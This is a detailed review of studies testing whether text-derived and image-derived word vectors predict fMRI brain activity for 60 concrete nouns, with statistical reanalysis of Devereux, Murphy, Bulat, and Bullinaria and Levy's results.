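| 7 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The averages are within 0.03 of each other, but individual scores range from 0.51 to 0.84. For participant 8, both kinds of triples scored close to the chance level of 0.50, while the SVD model scored 0.70. The verbs did better than SVD for five participants and worse for four.

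Devereux and colleagues compared the verbs, SVD and the reweighted triples with paired t-tests. This test takes the difference between two methods for each participant and divides the average difference by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample of participants to the next. With nine participants, the resulting t-value must be above 2.31 or below −2.31 to be significant at the 5% level. All three t-values were within 1.49 of zero, so none of the differences was significant. The researchers found this surprising because the methods use such different information. Their abstract concludes that automatically acquired representations can make "equally powerful predictions" about brain activity.

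### What the t-tests leave open

A non-significant difference can mean two methods are equally good or the experiment was too small to detect a difference. A confidence interval helps distinguish these possibilities because it gives the range of differences compatible with the data. Devereux and colleagues did not report one. The following calculation is not theirs, but it uses only the accuracies in their table.

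Subtracting the SVD score from the verb score for each participant gives +0.02, +0.16, −0.03, −0.02, +0.05, +0.02, +0.09, −0.06 and −0.07. These add up to 0.16, and their standard deviation is 0.074. The rest takes three steps:

Mean difference = 0.16 / 9 = 0.018

Standard error = 0.074 / √9 = 0.0247

95% interval = 0.018 ± 2.306 × 0.0247 = −0.04 to +0.075

The verbs could thus be anywhere from 0.04 worse than SVD to 0.075 better on average. In 2008, the hand-picked verbs beat the random words by 0.17, and the 2010 data are compatible with a true difference nearly half that size. The same calculation for the verbs and the reweighted triples gives a mean difference of 0.031 and an interval from −0.02 to +0.08.

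The small average difference between the verbs and SVD also depends on one participant. Participant 2's difference is +0.16, and the other eight sum to zero. With differences this variable, a study of nine participants has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 0.08 or larger.

Even this interval is too narrow for a general claim about extraction methods. It accounts for variation between participants but not between nouns. All nine participants saw the same 60 nouns, so a method that happens to suit those nouns would have an advantage in every participant's results.

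### A different figure in 2013

Kelly reprinted the table in the thesis with different scores for the unweighted triples, which now average 0.65 instead of 0.72. The scores for the verbs, SVD and the reweighted triples are unchanged. The unweighted triples score lower than before for every participant except the eighth, and Kelly reports that they did significantly worse than each of the other three methods. Kelly does not explain the change where the new figures appear, but they are presumably a correction.

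If 0.65 is right, the experiment did find a difference between extraction methods. The two triple methods use the same parser, rules and corpus, so the increase from 0.65 to 0.72 would come from the property norms. Triples extracted without the norms' probabilities would be clearly worse than the 25 verbs, and SVD would be the only remaining example of a method that does about as well without human judgements about particular concepts.

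The thesis also includes a companion experiment with EEG recordings of seven people silently naming photographs of mammals and tools. Four sets of text vectors had mean accuracies between 0.48 and 0.52 on a leave-two-out test. Again there were no significant differences, this time because none of the methods worked. Kelly calls the two brain-based evaluations "inconclusive" as a way of telling the methods apart, and suggests in the final chapter that such evaluations may be "too ambitious" for now. This reading is more cautious than the 2010 paper's and fits the numbers better. To evaluate later versions of the extraction program, Kelly went back to property norms, similarity ratings and human judges.

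### The same verbs in three laboratories

Pereira, Botvinick and Detre (2010), in *Learning semantic features for fMRI data from definitional text*, tested the same 25 verbs on the same scans for the same workshop. They followed the published procedure as closely as they could but could not reproduce the original scores exactly. Averaged over the nine participants, the verbs scored 0.77 in the original study, 0.75 for Devereux and colleagues and 0.80 for Pereira's team. The scores for individuals differ far more. If all three teams numbered the participants in the same way, the sixth scored 0.85, 0.66 and 0.77. Small choices in preparing the images, selecting voxels and fitting the regression can evidently change the average by more than the 0.018 difference between the verbs and SVD. Every method within a study goes through the same procedure, but a different procedure might have ranked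 the methods differently.

Pereira and colleagues also compared the verbs with a *topic model*, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They ran it on about 3,500 Wikipedia articles. The vector for a noun lists how much of each topic its article contains. On the leave-two-out test, these vectors averaged between 0.76 and 0.82, depending on the number of topics, so an automatic method was again close to the verbs.

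The two kinds of vectors differed more on a harder task. The researchers tried to identify the right category out of 12 and the right noun out of 60 from single brain images, without averaging over the six presentations. The Wikipedia vectors did as well as the verbs or better, and the advantage was significant for the four participants whose brain images were most consistent across presentations of the same noun. The tie on the leave-two-out test may therefore be due more to the test and the noise in the scans than to the vectors.

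### Pairs that fail in every brain

Devereux and colleagues also looked at which pairs each method got wrong. The table lists the six worst pairs for three of the methods:

| Method | Wrong for all nine participants | Right for only one participant |
|---|---|---|
| 25 verbs | bear and saw; bell and saw; bell and carrot; knife and bear | cup and saw; bear and tomato |
| SVD | cup and airplane; cup and lettuce; horse and beetle; chisel and arm | hammer and arm; dresser and arch |
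| Reweighted triples | spoon and knife; spoon and chisel; airplane and chisel; airplane and hand; airplane and tomato; dresser and chimney | None of the six |

When a method fails on a pair for all nine participants, noise is unlikely to be the cause. If a method had an independent 25% chance of failing for each participant, it would fail for all nine on only about one in 260,000 pairs. The likely cause is the text vector, which is the same for every participant.

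Devereux and colleagues attribute the problem with the verbs to words that are not always nouns. The web counts don't record parts of speech, so the vector for the tool *saw* also includes counts for *saw* as the past tense of *see*, and the vector for *bear* includes counts from phrases such as "can't bear to listen". Mitchell's team had left *saw* out of the forms of the verb *see*, but this didn't remove the verb uses from the noun's counts. Parts of speech don't explain *bell* and *carrot*, where the cause may be mentions of bell peppers.

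The methods that use the BNC have other problems. *Chisel* is rare in the corpus, and *arm* has more than one meaning as a noun. *Spoon* and *knife* are so similar that the model has little basis for distinguishing them. *Airplane* is rare because British writers spell it *aeroplane*, which the researchers admit would have been the better search term. Each noun occurs in 59 of the 1,770 pairs, or 3.3%. Replacing a vector that always fails with one that always succeeds would add 0.033 to a method's accuracy, and replacing one that performs at chance would add half as much. Searching for *aeroplane* instead could therefore improve accuracy by nearly as much as the difference between the verbs and SVD.

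These explanations are plausible, but they come after the fact and cover only a handful of pairs. They also don't show which aspect of a concept a vector gets wrong, which is what the researchers had hoped to learn from brain data. The list of failures identifies bad vectors, such as the one for *saw*, but a comparison with similarity ratings could have done that too.

### Corpus, compression and norms

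The 25-verb model differs from the other three in both corpus and extraction method. Its web corpus is 10,000 times larger than the BNC and consists of strings of at most five words, whereas the SVD model counts words anywhere in the same sentence. Devereux and colleagues consider their result more impressive because their methods nearly matched the verbs with far less text. The result does show that 100 million words are enough for a decent score. But it doesn't show that the extraction methods are equally good, because a worse method with more text can tie with a better method that has less. To separate the effects of corpus and method, the researchers would have had to count the 25 verbs in the BNC or run their own methods on the web text.

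SVD and the unweighted triples give the cleanest comparison because both come from the same corpus. The parser and 15 rules used to extract the triples brought no visible benefit. The triples scored 0.72, or 0.65 if the later figure is correct, while SVD, which is based on simple counts of words in the same sentence, scored 0.73.

Compression may have made the methods more alike. Telling 12 categories apart takes at most 11 dimensions, so 25 components leave ample room for categories. The 22% to 37% of the variance that PCA discarded probably included some of the finer detail that distinguishes a spoon from a knife. This loss would hardly affect scores on the leave-two-out test, because so few of its pairs consist of nouns from the same category. Four methods that all group clothing with clothing and animals with animals can be expected to get similar scores, whatever else their vectors contain.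 However, the verb vectors were not compressed, so only the other methods can have lost information this way. With more components, and a regression that can handle them, those methods might have scored higher than the verb vectors.

The property norms are a particular problem for the fourth method, because its probabilities include knowledge about categories that people supplied, such as that clothes go with materials and fruit with plant parts. The method therefore can't show how much about a concept can be learned from text alone. The unweighted triples also depend on some human help. To write the 15 rules, Kelly and colleagues took features from the norms for a few concepts, looked up Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both concept and feature, and turned the grammatical paths between them into rules. This guidance is much weaker, since a rule about direct objects contains no information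 about any particular concept.

### Are sensory-motor verbs special?

Mitchell and colleagues called their verbs "somewhat distinctive" because none of the random word sets predicted brain activity nearly as well. Devereux and colleagues reply that general features, with "no a priori distinction on sensory-motor properties", may predict it equally well.

Their results show that a model can predict these brain images reasonably well without a hand-picked list of sensory and motor verbs. The SVD model scored 0.73 using neighbouring words that nobody had chosen for their connection with the senses. This weakens the inference from the verbs' success in 2008. Most of the verbs' advantage disappears when the rival features are relevant to the nouns, which many of the random words were not.

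Sensory and motor content may still have a special place in the brain's representation of objects, because the rival methods can capture it too. For *swan* and *screwdriver*, the extracted triples include *be white*, *have feather*, *be sharp* and *use handle*, all of which describe how something looks or feels or how people use it. A model built from such features could succeed because of its sensory content, even though nobody singled that content out. Two models with equal scores may also predict different parts of the brain's response. The verbs might do better in regions involved in movement and the triples elsewhere, and an average over 500 voxels would hide the difference. To find out, the researchers would have had to put both sets of vectors into one regression and measure what each adds to the other.

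The 2010 study gives good reason to doubt that the 25 verbs are uniquely suited to predicting brain activity, but little reason to think that the extraction method doesn't matter. Brian Murphy's team in 2012 and Luana Bulat's team in 2017 compared a wider range of methods on the same 60 nouns.

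## Murphy 2012 and Bulat 2017: wider comparisons on the same 60 nouns

Devereux, Kelly and Korhonen found no significant differences between their methods in 2010, but not all of the methods used the same corpus. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing every vector from the same 50 million English web pages, which contained 16 billion words. They varied what counts as a word's context. In 2017, a Cambridge team led by Luana Bulat added vectors made from photographs and from people's word associations. Both teams used the 2008 scans, the 500 most stable voxels and the leave-two-out test.

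### One corpus, seven kinds of context

Murphy's team processed every kind of context the same way, with PPMI, SVD (300 or 1,000 dimensions) and ridge regression. Their corpus of 16 billion words helps with rare words. *Igloo*, the rarest of the 60 nouns, occurs about 0.3 times per million words, so it would occur nearly 5,000 times in that corpus but 30 times in the 100 million words that Devereux's team used.

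For the word *John* in the sentence "John likes cake", the seven kinds of context are:

| Kind of context | What the program counts for *John* |
|---|---|
| Document | The web page that contains the sentence |
| Word form | *likes*, *cake* |
| Stemmed | The same words without endings, so that *likes* and *liked* count as one |
| Directional | *likes* on the right, *cake* on the right |
| Part of speech | *likes* as a verb, *cake* as a noun |
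| Sequence | "likes", "likes cake" |
| Dependency | Being the subject of *likes* |

Document contexts group words by topic, so the nearest neighbours of *judge* might be *lawyer*, *court* and *prison*. The other kinds of context group words that can replace each other in a sentence, so its neighbours might be *athlete*, *singer* and *fire-fighter*.

Murphy and colleagues thought that dependency contexts might work best. In "John seems to really really like cake", *like* is five words away from *John*. The word-form program looks only four words to either side, so it misses *like* and counts *really* twice. A parser finds that *John* is the subject of *like*. However, parsing billions of words takes a lot of computing, and parsers make mistakes. The one in this study gets about 85% of grammatical links right.

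### A small lead for dependency contexts

Leave-two-out accuracy, averaged over the nine participants, was as follows:

| Kind of context | 300 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Directional | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Word form | 78.1% | 80.0% |
| Part of speech | 77.9% | 80.0% |
| Sequence | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Document | 79.9% | 76.2% |
| Stemmed | 77.9% | 76.2% |

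The researchers also tested two sets of vectors that rely on human choices. The first used the 25 verbs from 2008, with new counts from the new corpus, and scored 78.5%. For the second, online workers answered 218 questions about each noun, such as whether it is man-made or whether they see it daily, on a scale from 1 to 5. These *elicited properties* scored 83.5%. The dependency vectors came within half a percentage point of that without anyone answering questions about particular nouns. They also beat the verbs by 4.6 points on the same text, although they used 1,000 numbers per noun instead of 25.

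The number of dimensions affects the order. Going from 300 to 1,000 raised five of the seven scores, but lowered the document score by 3.7 points. Topics predicted brain activity slightly better than neighbouring words did with 300 dimensions, but worse with 1,000. Dependency and directional contexts came first and second both times. The minimum count for a co-occurrence mattered less. With 300 dimensions, raising it from 20 to 50 changed no score by more than 1.5 points.

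Murphy and colleagues warn that 60 words are too few for firm conclusions about which model is better. Some differences were significant across the 15,930 tests, but those tests all reuse the same nouns. A single noun with a bad vector could produce the entire 2.9-point gap between dependency and directional contexts.

Vectors with similar scores can contain different information. When the researchers used regression to predict one set of vectors from another, three of the window-based sets were nearly interchangeable, but the document and sequence vectors had much less in common with the rest. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the scores are similar because noise in the scans may limit all the models, or because topic and substitutability separate these particular nouns equally well. For example, a vector that puts *celery* near *soup* and one that puts it near *spinach* will both keep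 it away from *airplane*.

For practical purposes, they were most impressed by the directional vectors, which need no parser and little computing. English word order is fairly fixed, with an adjective such as *shaky* usually coming before its noun and a verb such as *donate* usually coming after its subject. Recording whether a word appears to the left or right of the noun is therefore a decent substitute for parsing the grammar. This method would presumably work less well in a language with freer word order.

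### Scoring vectors without a regression

Ordinary regression works poorly when vectors have more entries than there are training nouns. Anderson, Zinszer and Raizada (2016) faced this problem in *Representational similarity encoding for fMRI*, where they used text vectors of 500 entries with the 60-noun scans. They proposed two methods that have no weights to learn.

*Similarity-based encoding* predicts the brain image for a new noun as a weighted average of the images for the other nouns:

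b_new = (r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + … + r₅₈b₅₈) / C

Here b₁ is the brain image for the first training noun, r₁ is the correlation between that noun's vector and the new noun's vector, and so on. C is the sum of the absolute values of the correlations. In an invented example with only two training nouns, the vector for *celery* correlates 0.6 with the vector for *corn* and −0.2 with the vector for *hammer*. If a voxel's response is 0.5 to *corn* and −0.3 to *hammer*, its predicted response to *celery* is (0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.3)) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.45.

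*Similarity-based decoding* compares correlations between nouns rather than predicting an image. It correlates each of the two test nouns with the other 58 nouns, once using the word vectors and once using the brain images. If the test nouns are *celery* and *airplane*, each has two lists of 58 numbers. The test succeeds if the word-vector lists match the brain-image lists better when paired correctly than when swapped. This amounts to representational similarity analysis in the form of a leave-two-out test.

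Because neither method can reweight the entries of a vector, a high score is evidence for a structural proxy. The 500-entry text vectors reached 83% with similarity-based encoding and 84% with decoding, and the 25 verbs reached 76% and 78%. The verbs did better here than in the 2013 similarity analysis of 11 categories, where their fit to the brain data was not significant. Part of the reason is the leave-two-out format, which makes a weak match easier to tell from chance, as Xu, Murphy and Fyshe (2016) point out in *BrainBench*.

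### Text, associations and photographs

Bulat, Clark and Shutova (2017), in *Speaking, Seeing, Understanding*, scored 12 sets of vectors with ridge regression and with both similarity methods. One was the original set of 25-verb vectors, and seven came from Wikipedia. Two of the Wikipedia sets are *sparse*, with 10,000 PPMI values per noun, mostly zeros. One of these uses words in the same sentence as the noun, and the other uses dependency relations. The other five Wikipedia sets are *dense*, with 300 numbers per noun and few zeros. The researchers made two of them by applying SVD to the sparse sets and three with skip-gram, using a two-word window for one, a five-word window for another and dependency relations for the third.

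The association vectors come from a project in which more than 100,000 fluent English speakers named three words that a given word brought to mind. Bulat and colleagues counted the answers as if they were context words in a corpus and converted the counts to PPMI. Each noun's vector has 9,854 entries, one per possible answer.

For the image vectors, they took ten pictures of each noun from Google Images and fed them to a neural network that classifies photographs. They read out 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers and averaged them over the ten pictures. Finally, they made combined vectors by joining image vectors to text or association vectors. The mean accuracies were:

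| Vectors | Regression | Similarity-based encoding | Similarity-based decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 verbs | 70% | 73% | 75% |
| Word counts, sparse | 70% | 76% | 77% |
| Word counts after SVD | 66% | 78% | 79% |
| Dependency counts, sparse | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| Dependency counts after SVD | 67% | 78% | 79% |
| Skip-gram, two-word window | 66% | 78% | 79% |
| Skip-gram, five-word window | 66% | 78% | 79% |
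| Skip-gram, dependencies | 67% | 78% | 78% |
| Associations | 72% | 77% | 77% |
| Images | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| Images and associations | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| Images and 25 verbs | 74% | 82% | 83% |

Bulat and colleagues conclude that images predict brain activity for concrete nouns better than text does, that sparse text vectors tend to do better than dense ones, and that association vectors do at least as well as text vectors. Only the first conclusion holds for all three scoring methods. Image vectors always come first, and their lead over text vectors is significant in every comparison except the one with the 25-verb vectors in the regression.

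Sparse vectors have an advantage only in the regression. With similarity-based decoding, compressing the word counts with SVD raised the score from 77% to 79%. Association vectors also lead the text vectors only in the regression, where their lead is significant over the dense sets but not over the sparse ones. With the similarity methods, they score slightly below most text vectors. The 25-verb vectors tie for the top score among text vectors in the regression but come last in the other two columns.

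Two results give reason to trust the regression column least. The 25-verb vectors reached only 70% here, less than in any of the three earlier studies that used them on these scans. With regression, the compressed dependency vectors scored 32% for the sixth participant, far below chance, but they scored 67% and 70% for the same person with the similarity methods. The vectors evidently contained information that the regression did not capture.

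Puzzlingly, the combined vectors also scored the same as images alone in the decoding test for every participant, to two decimal places, whether the added part had 25 entries or 9,854. The added part can hardly have changed the similarities between nouns, so this result is weak evidence that text adds nothing to images. In 2013, a different team led by Andrew Anderson found that combining text and images gave the best fit to the same scans.

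### Do images beat text?

The image vectors' 4-point lead in the decoding test was consistent across participants. The image vectors beat skip-gram with a two-word window for eight participants and tied with it for the ninth. Bulat and colleagues see this as support for theories in which perception contributes to concepts. However, a network that classifies photographs is good at detecting shapes, so the lead may partly reflect the line drawings participants saw on the screen.

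The drawings are less of a worry for the text vectors. In *BrainBench*, Xu and colleagues first removed the part of the brain signal that they could predict from 11 visual properties, such as the length of the word and the number of white pixels. Skip-gram and GloVe vectors still did well on what remained. Eleven properties can't describe a drawing completely, but the result makes it less likely that text vectors succeed only because similar objects have similar outlines. Xu's team didn't test image vectors.

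The lead also depends on which text and photographs a researcher uses. In 2016, Anderson and colleagues tested 500-entry text vectors built from 2.8 billion words. With similarity-based decoding, these vectors scored 84% on the same scans, about the same as Bulat's image vectors. Some of that high score may be due to how Anderson and colleagues prepared the scans, since the 25 verbs also scored 3 points higher in their study than in Bulat's.

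*Deconstructing multimodality* (Davis, Bulat and colleagues, 2019) compared skip-gram with vectors from two image collections, using 50 of the 60 nouns. Skip-gram scored 79%. Vectors from whole pictures scored 80% with Google images and 71% with Visual Genome, whose pictures contain more objects on average. This 9-point gap is more than twice the lead that images had over text in the 2017 study. Cropping the Visual Genome pictures to the object itself raised their score to 77%.

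A test with different words and no drawings found no advantage for images. In 2017, Anderson, Kiela and colleagues, in *Visually Grounded and Textual Semantic Models Differentially Decode Brain Activity*, analysed scans of nine Italian speakers who had read 70 nouns about law and music, such as *violino* (violin) and *giustizia* (justice). For each noun, the participants imagined a situation that they associated with it. The researchers split the nouns into a more concrete and a more abstract half according to people's ratings. They made image vectors from 20 Google pictures per noun, and text vectors by running skip-gram on the Italian and English Wikipedias. With similarity-based decoding, the mean accuracies were:

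| Nouns | Images | Text (both languages) |
|---|---|---|
| More concrete half | 70% | 76% |
| More abstract half | 58% | 68% |

The difference was significant for abstract nouns but not for concrete ones. Anderson and colleagues relate this to *dual coding theory*, which holds that the brain stores concrete concepts in both visual and verbal form, but abstract ones only in verbal form. The pattern fits the theory but isn't strong support for it. Text was ahead in both halves, by 6 and 10 points, and the researchers tested each half separately. A significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the gap is larger for abstract nouns.

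Poor scores may also result from the pictures used. A search for *corruption* returned reasonable pictures of men in suits secretly exchanging money, but a search for *pitch* in the musical sense returned many football pitches. A poor score with such pictures doesn't mean that the concept has no visual side.

Anderson and colleagues offer several reasons why images did less well on concrete nouns than in earlier work. Even the more concrete half of their list, which includes *singer* and *prison*, is less concrete than the 60 nouns. They used 20 pictures per noun, compared with about 350 in one of their earlier studies. Imagining a situation may also bring in more context than thinking about an object's properties. The lack of drawings is another possible reason, but probably not the whole explanation, because people in that earlier study read the names of objects and images still added something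 to text.

On present evidence, Bulat's first finding applies to particular photographs, compared with particular text vectors, for objects that people were looking at. It does not establish that text in general lacks information that pictures contain. People write, for example, that lemons and bananas are both yellow. Anderson and colleagues found no significant gain from adding images to text, and they infer that the text vectors already contained much of the visual information.

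### Other tests, other rankings

Murphy's team found an advantage for dependency contexts, but later results are mixed. In Bulat's study, dependency vectors were at most 2 points better than the matching vectors without dependencies, and they showed no advantage in the regression. By contrast, *Experiential, Distributional and Dependency-based Word Embeddings have Complementary Roles* (Abnar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) compared eight sets of vectors on the 60 nouns, and a dependency-based version of skip-gram had the best average, 80%. The ranking varied between participants, and the 25-verb vectors came first for at least one.

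Abnar's team then ran the test backwards, predicting the word vector from the brain image. GloVe now came first with 90%, and the verbs scored much lower than before. The team takes GloVe's score as support for the idea that the contexts of words play a major role in how people learn meanings. But GloVe may simply have scored well because vectors that keep the categories far apart are easier to match when they are the target, regardless of how the brain uses context.

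The errors also differ. The dependency-based vectors did worst on *fly*, probably because the word appears in text more often as a verb than as the name of an insect, while GloVe did better on it. Adding the 25 verbs to the dependency-based vectors raised the score from 80% to 82%, so the verbs added a little information that those vectors lacked.

The ranking of models can also change with the type of scanner. *BrainBench* includes MEG recordings of nine other people who saw the same 60 nouns, and its six models ranked differently on these recordings than on the fMRI data. A model that places English and German words in a shared space scored highest on MEG. Xu and colleagues decline to name a best model because the six were trained on different corpora.

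None of these improvements has helped much with similar nouns. On the 120 pairs from the same category, such as *dog* and *cat*, Bulat's combined vectors averaged between 61% and 63% across the three scoring methods, compared with 62% for the 25 verbs in 2008. Matching two items at a time is also a lenient way to score a model. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023), a survey of more than 30 studies, describes a reanalysis of another dataset in which pairwise matching was the only one of several measures to give a positive result.

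Better brain data can raise the scores without any change to the vectors. In 2016, Anderson and colleagues averaged the brain similarities of all nine participants before decoding. Accuracy rose from 84% to 93% for the text vectors and from 78% to 86% for the verbs. For the Italian nouns, averaging raised the text score from 76% to 97%. Averaging cancels noise, but it also cancels real differences between people. Vectors learned from the writing of many authors may suit an average person better than any individual. Bullinaria and Levy examined in 2013 how far noise limits the scores on the 60 nouns.

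## Bullinaria and Levy, 2013: what limits the 60-noun test

By 2012, several teams had tried to improve on the 25 verbs, but none had gained much accuracy. Levy and Bullinaria (2012), in *Using Enriched Semantic Representations in Predictions of Human Brain Activity*, gave each noun 10,000 PPMI values instead of 25 verb counts. Mean accuracy on the leave-two-out test rose from 0.79 to 0.85. They had hoped for more, because telling two nouns apart after training on 58 others doesn't seem very hard, and they suspected that the fMRI data was limiting accuracy.

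In 2013, Bullinaria and Levy tested what limits accuracy on the 60-noun test. Low scores could come from poor word vectors, noisy scans, or a linear regression that cannot connect the two. They replaced the vectors and the scans with versions of known quality and checked how far accuracy rose. They built their own vectors from two billion words of web text, counting only the words directly to the left and right of each noun. None of the vectors that Murphy's team tested in 2012 had scored higher, including those with dependency contexts.

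### Cluster purity

To judge vectors and scans separately, the researchers needed a measure that involves no regression. They chose *cluster purity*. A clustering program sorts the 60 nouns into groups by the cosines between their vectors, without access to the 12 categories. Purity is the share of nouns that belong to the most common category in their group:

purity = (1/n) × Σ_r max_c n_rc

Here n is the number of nouns, and n_rc is the number of nouns from category c in group r. If a group consists of *hammer*, *chisel*, *saw*, *knife* and *spoon*, it adds 3 to the sum, for the three tools.

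The 25-verb vectors have a purity of 0.47, meaning that 28 of the 60 nouns belong to the most common category in their group. Bullinaria and Levy's own vectors reach 0.83, or 50 nouns. The brain images average only 0.43. Even pure noise gives a purity above zero, because every group has a most common category. When the researchers added heavy noise to artificial scans, purity levelled off at about 0.35, so the real scans group the nouns by category only slightly better than noise does.

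Purity is a rough guide to accuracy. In Levy and Bullinaria's figures for individuals, participant 1 had the highest purity (0.53) and the highest accuracy (0.92), and participant 8 had the lowest purity (0.33) and the lowest accuracy (0.73). But participant 9 reached an accuracy of 0.88 with a purity of 0.38. Participant 8's accuracy is also well above chance, although the purity of those scans is no better than that of noise. The regression evidently uses information in the scans that the clustering program does not capture.

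### Artificial brain data

Bullinaria and Levy then generated artificial scans with a known amount of signal. Each artificial brain had 4,000 voxels, which started with random activity between 0 and 1. Each category had 100 voxels of its own, and each noun added x to 80 of its category's voxels, with a different 80 for each noun. The researchers generated six presentations for each of nine artificial participants and processed the results in the same way as the real scans.

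These data contain categories and nothing else about meaning. Tools are no more similar to kitchen items than to insects, and any differences between *hammer* and *chisel* are random. The model therefore has to guess when both test nouns come from the same category. For nouns from different categories, accuracy rises with x:

- At x = 0.125, the artificial scans have the same purity as the real ones. With the researchers' own vectors, accuracy is also about the same.
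- From x = 0.15, accuracy is higher than with the real scans.
- From x = 0.3, the model gets every pair right, provided that the word vectors also have a purity of 1.

Linear regression can thus do this part of the task perfectly if both the vectors and the scans separate the categories cleanly.

The 25 verbs don't fit this pattern. They do much better with the real scans than with artificial scans of the same purity, and Bullinaria and Levy don't explain why. Perhaps the verb vectors capture similarities between categories. For example, people manipulate both tools and kitchen items, and a real brain may respond to the two similarly, but the artificial scans don't include this similarity.

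Showing each noun more often would probably not have improved the real scans much, since accuracy hardly rose after the first three or four of the six presentations. The researchers needed more presentations to reach the same accuracy when they started from the last ones instead of the first, probably because participants grew tired and moved more during their hour in the scanner.

### A cleaned word list

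Even with strong artificial signals, Bullinaria and Levy's vectors made some mistakes on the original nouns. The researchers blamed the word list. They replaced the ambiguous *bear* and *saw* with *pig* and *spanner*, and *glass*, *knife* and *igloo* with *bowl*, *plate* and *cottage*. They also replaced all the furniture with birds and the miscellaneous man-made objects with fruit. With these 15 changes, the purity of their vectors rose from 0.83 to 1.

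Nobody had scanned people thinking about spanners or plates, so the new list could not be tried on real brain data. The researchers instead dropped the furniture, kitchen items and man-made objects from the original list. The vectors for the remaining 45 nouns also have a purity of 1. For comparison, they used random selections of nine categories and of 45 nouns:

| Nouns | Real scans | Artificial scans (x = 0.5) |
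|---|---|---|
| 45 nouns with a purity of 1 | 0.844 | 0.958 |
| Nine random categories | 0.819 | 0.950 |
| 45 random nouns | 0.827 | 0.960 |

Nine categories of five nouns make 990 pairs, 90 of them within a category. A model that guesses on those 90 and gets the rest right scores 945/990, or 0.955, so the artificial scans bring accuracy about as high as it can go. Choosing nouns with cleaner vectors raised accuracy on the real scans by only about 0.02, while replacing the real scans with strong artificial ones raised it by 0.11 to 0.13. This is the best evidence in the study that the scans limit the scores more than the vectors do.

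### Random vectors with the right categories

The most revealing control pairs the real scans with meaningless vectors. Bullinaria and Levy drew 12 random vectors of 25 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category. For each of a category's five nouns, they added a new set of random numbers between 0 and 0.2 to the category's vector. They kept the first ten complete sets with a purity of 1, which took 35 attempts, and averaged the results. The vector for *hammer* is close to the vector for *chisel*, but contains no other information about hammers.

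In a related control, they kept real text vectors but gave each category the vectors of another, so that all the tools might get the vectors of vegetables. Accuracy on the real scans was as follows:

| Vectors | Nouns from different categories | Nouns from the same category |
|---|---|---|
| 25 verbs | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Bullinaria and Levy's own | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Text vectors of the wrong category | 0.80 | Chance |
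| Random vectors grouped by category | 0.81 | Chance |

On pairs from different categories, the random vectors did as well as the 25 verbs but significantly worse than the researchers' own vectors. These pairs make up 1,650 of the 1,770. If the random vectors get half of the 120 same-category pairs right, their overall accuracy is about 0.79, the same as the verbs' accuracy in this study.

Random numbers can do this well because any vectors that group the nouns by category can succeed on the test, whatever else they contain. When the test nouns are *hammer* and *airplane*, the training set still includes four other tools and four other vehicles. The regression learns what the brain images of the four tools have in common and predicts something similar for *hammer*, since its vector is close to theirs. The prediction only has to fit the image for *hammer* better than the image for *airplane*.

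A score of about 0.8 on the 60 nouns is therefore not evidence that a vector captures anything finer than the category. The evidence for finer detail is the margin by which a set of vectors outscores the random ones. Bullinaria and Levy's vectors do so by 0.05 on pairs from different categories and by 0.12 on pairs from the same category. Devereux and colleagues reported averages of 0.72 to 0.75 in 2010, which are lower than the random vectors' 0.79, though the two studies used different regressions.

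The same-category scores are also weak. The 0.62 threshold for one participant on the full test is only a rough guide for an average over nine people and 120 pairs, but by that standard the better of the two scores is borderline. When Bullinaria and Levy scored each prediction separately, their own richer vectors got 0.55 and the verbs 0.57, both below the corresponding threshold of 0.58. The richer vectors' overall lead therefore comes from pairs from different categories.

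Random vectors without categories do much worse. Beinborn, Abnar and Choenni (2019), in *Robust Evaluation of Language–Brain Encoding Experiments*, gave each of the 60 nouns an unrelated random vector and got 0.54, compared with 0.67 for vectors from ELMo, an early contextual language model. So the random vectors in 2013 succeeded mostly because they were grouped by category, not because the regression was flexible.

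Beinborn and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which counts a pair as correct only if each prediction fits its own image better than the other one. ELMo's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.26. Often both predictions resembled the same image, which can still count as correct under the usual rule. In simulations without noise, Bullinaria and Levy found that the model got every same-category pair right by the usual rule, although up to 30% of the individual predictions were wrong.

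The same problem arises without brain data. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, trained models to predict property norms and experiential attributes from BERT's embeddings. The models could predict even random features to some degree, which undermines other researchers' use of successful prediction as proof that the embeddings contain those properties. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that such predictions mostly reflect which words lie close together in the embedding space, rather than information about particular properties. Researchers have since used simple controls to explain the brain scores of transformers too.

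### More than category membership

The scans contain more than category information. Bullinaria and Levy repeated the 2008 test that removes both test nouns' categories from the training set, so that the model has to rely on relations between categories. With artificial scans that have no such relations, accuracy fell to chance. With the real scans, it fell only from 0.79 to 0.74 for the verbs and from 0.85 to 0.79 for Bullinaria and Levy's own vectors.

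The random vectors would presumably fail this test, because their numbers for tools have no systematic relation to their numbers for kitchen items. The test is therefore better evidence about meaning than the standard version. But it favours the richer vectors less clearly, since both kinds of vectors got about 0.67 when the researchers scored each prediction separately.

The text vectors of the wrong category support the same conclusion. They group the nouns perfectly but get the relations between groups wrong, and they scored 0.80, compared with 0.86 for the genuine vectors. The difference suggests that the similarities between categories in the genuine vectors partly match those in the brain.

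The evidence of agreement is weaker for individual nouns. In the 2013 similarity analysis by Anderson and colleagues, the correlation between text vectors and brain images was 0.44 for whole categories but only 0.13 for single nouns. Some of this drop is due to noise, which partly cancels out when researchers average the nouns in a category. The 0.13 correlation is still statistically significant, so text vectors contain a little of the information that distinguishes individual nouns in the scans.

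### Are the vectors nearly perfect?

Bullinaria and Levy conclude that the best text vectors are "already operating nearly perfectly", at least for unambiguous concrete nouns, and that the quality of the fMRI data is the main limit on test performance. The claim about the fMRI data has better support than the claim about the vectors.

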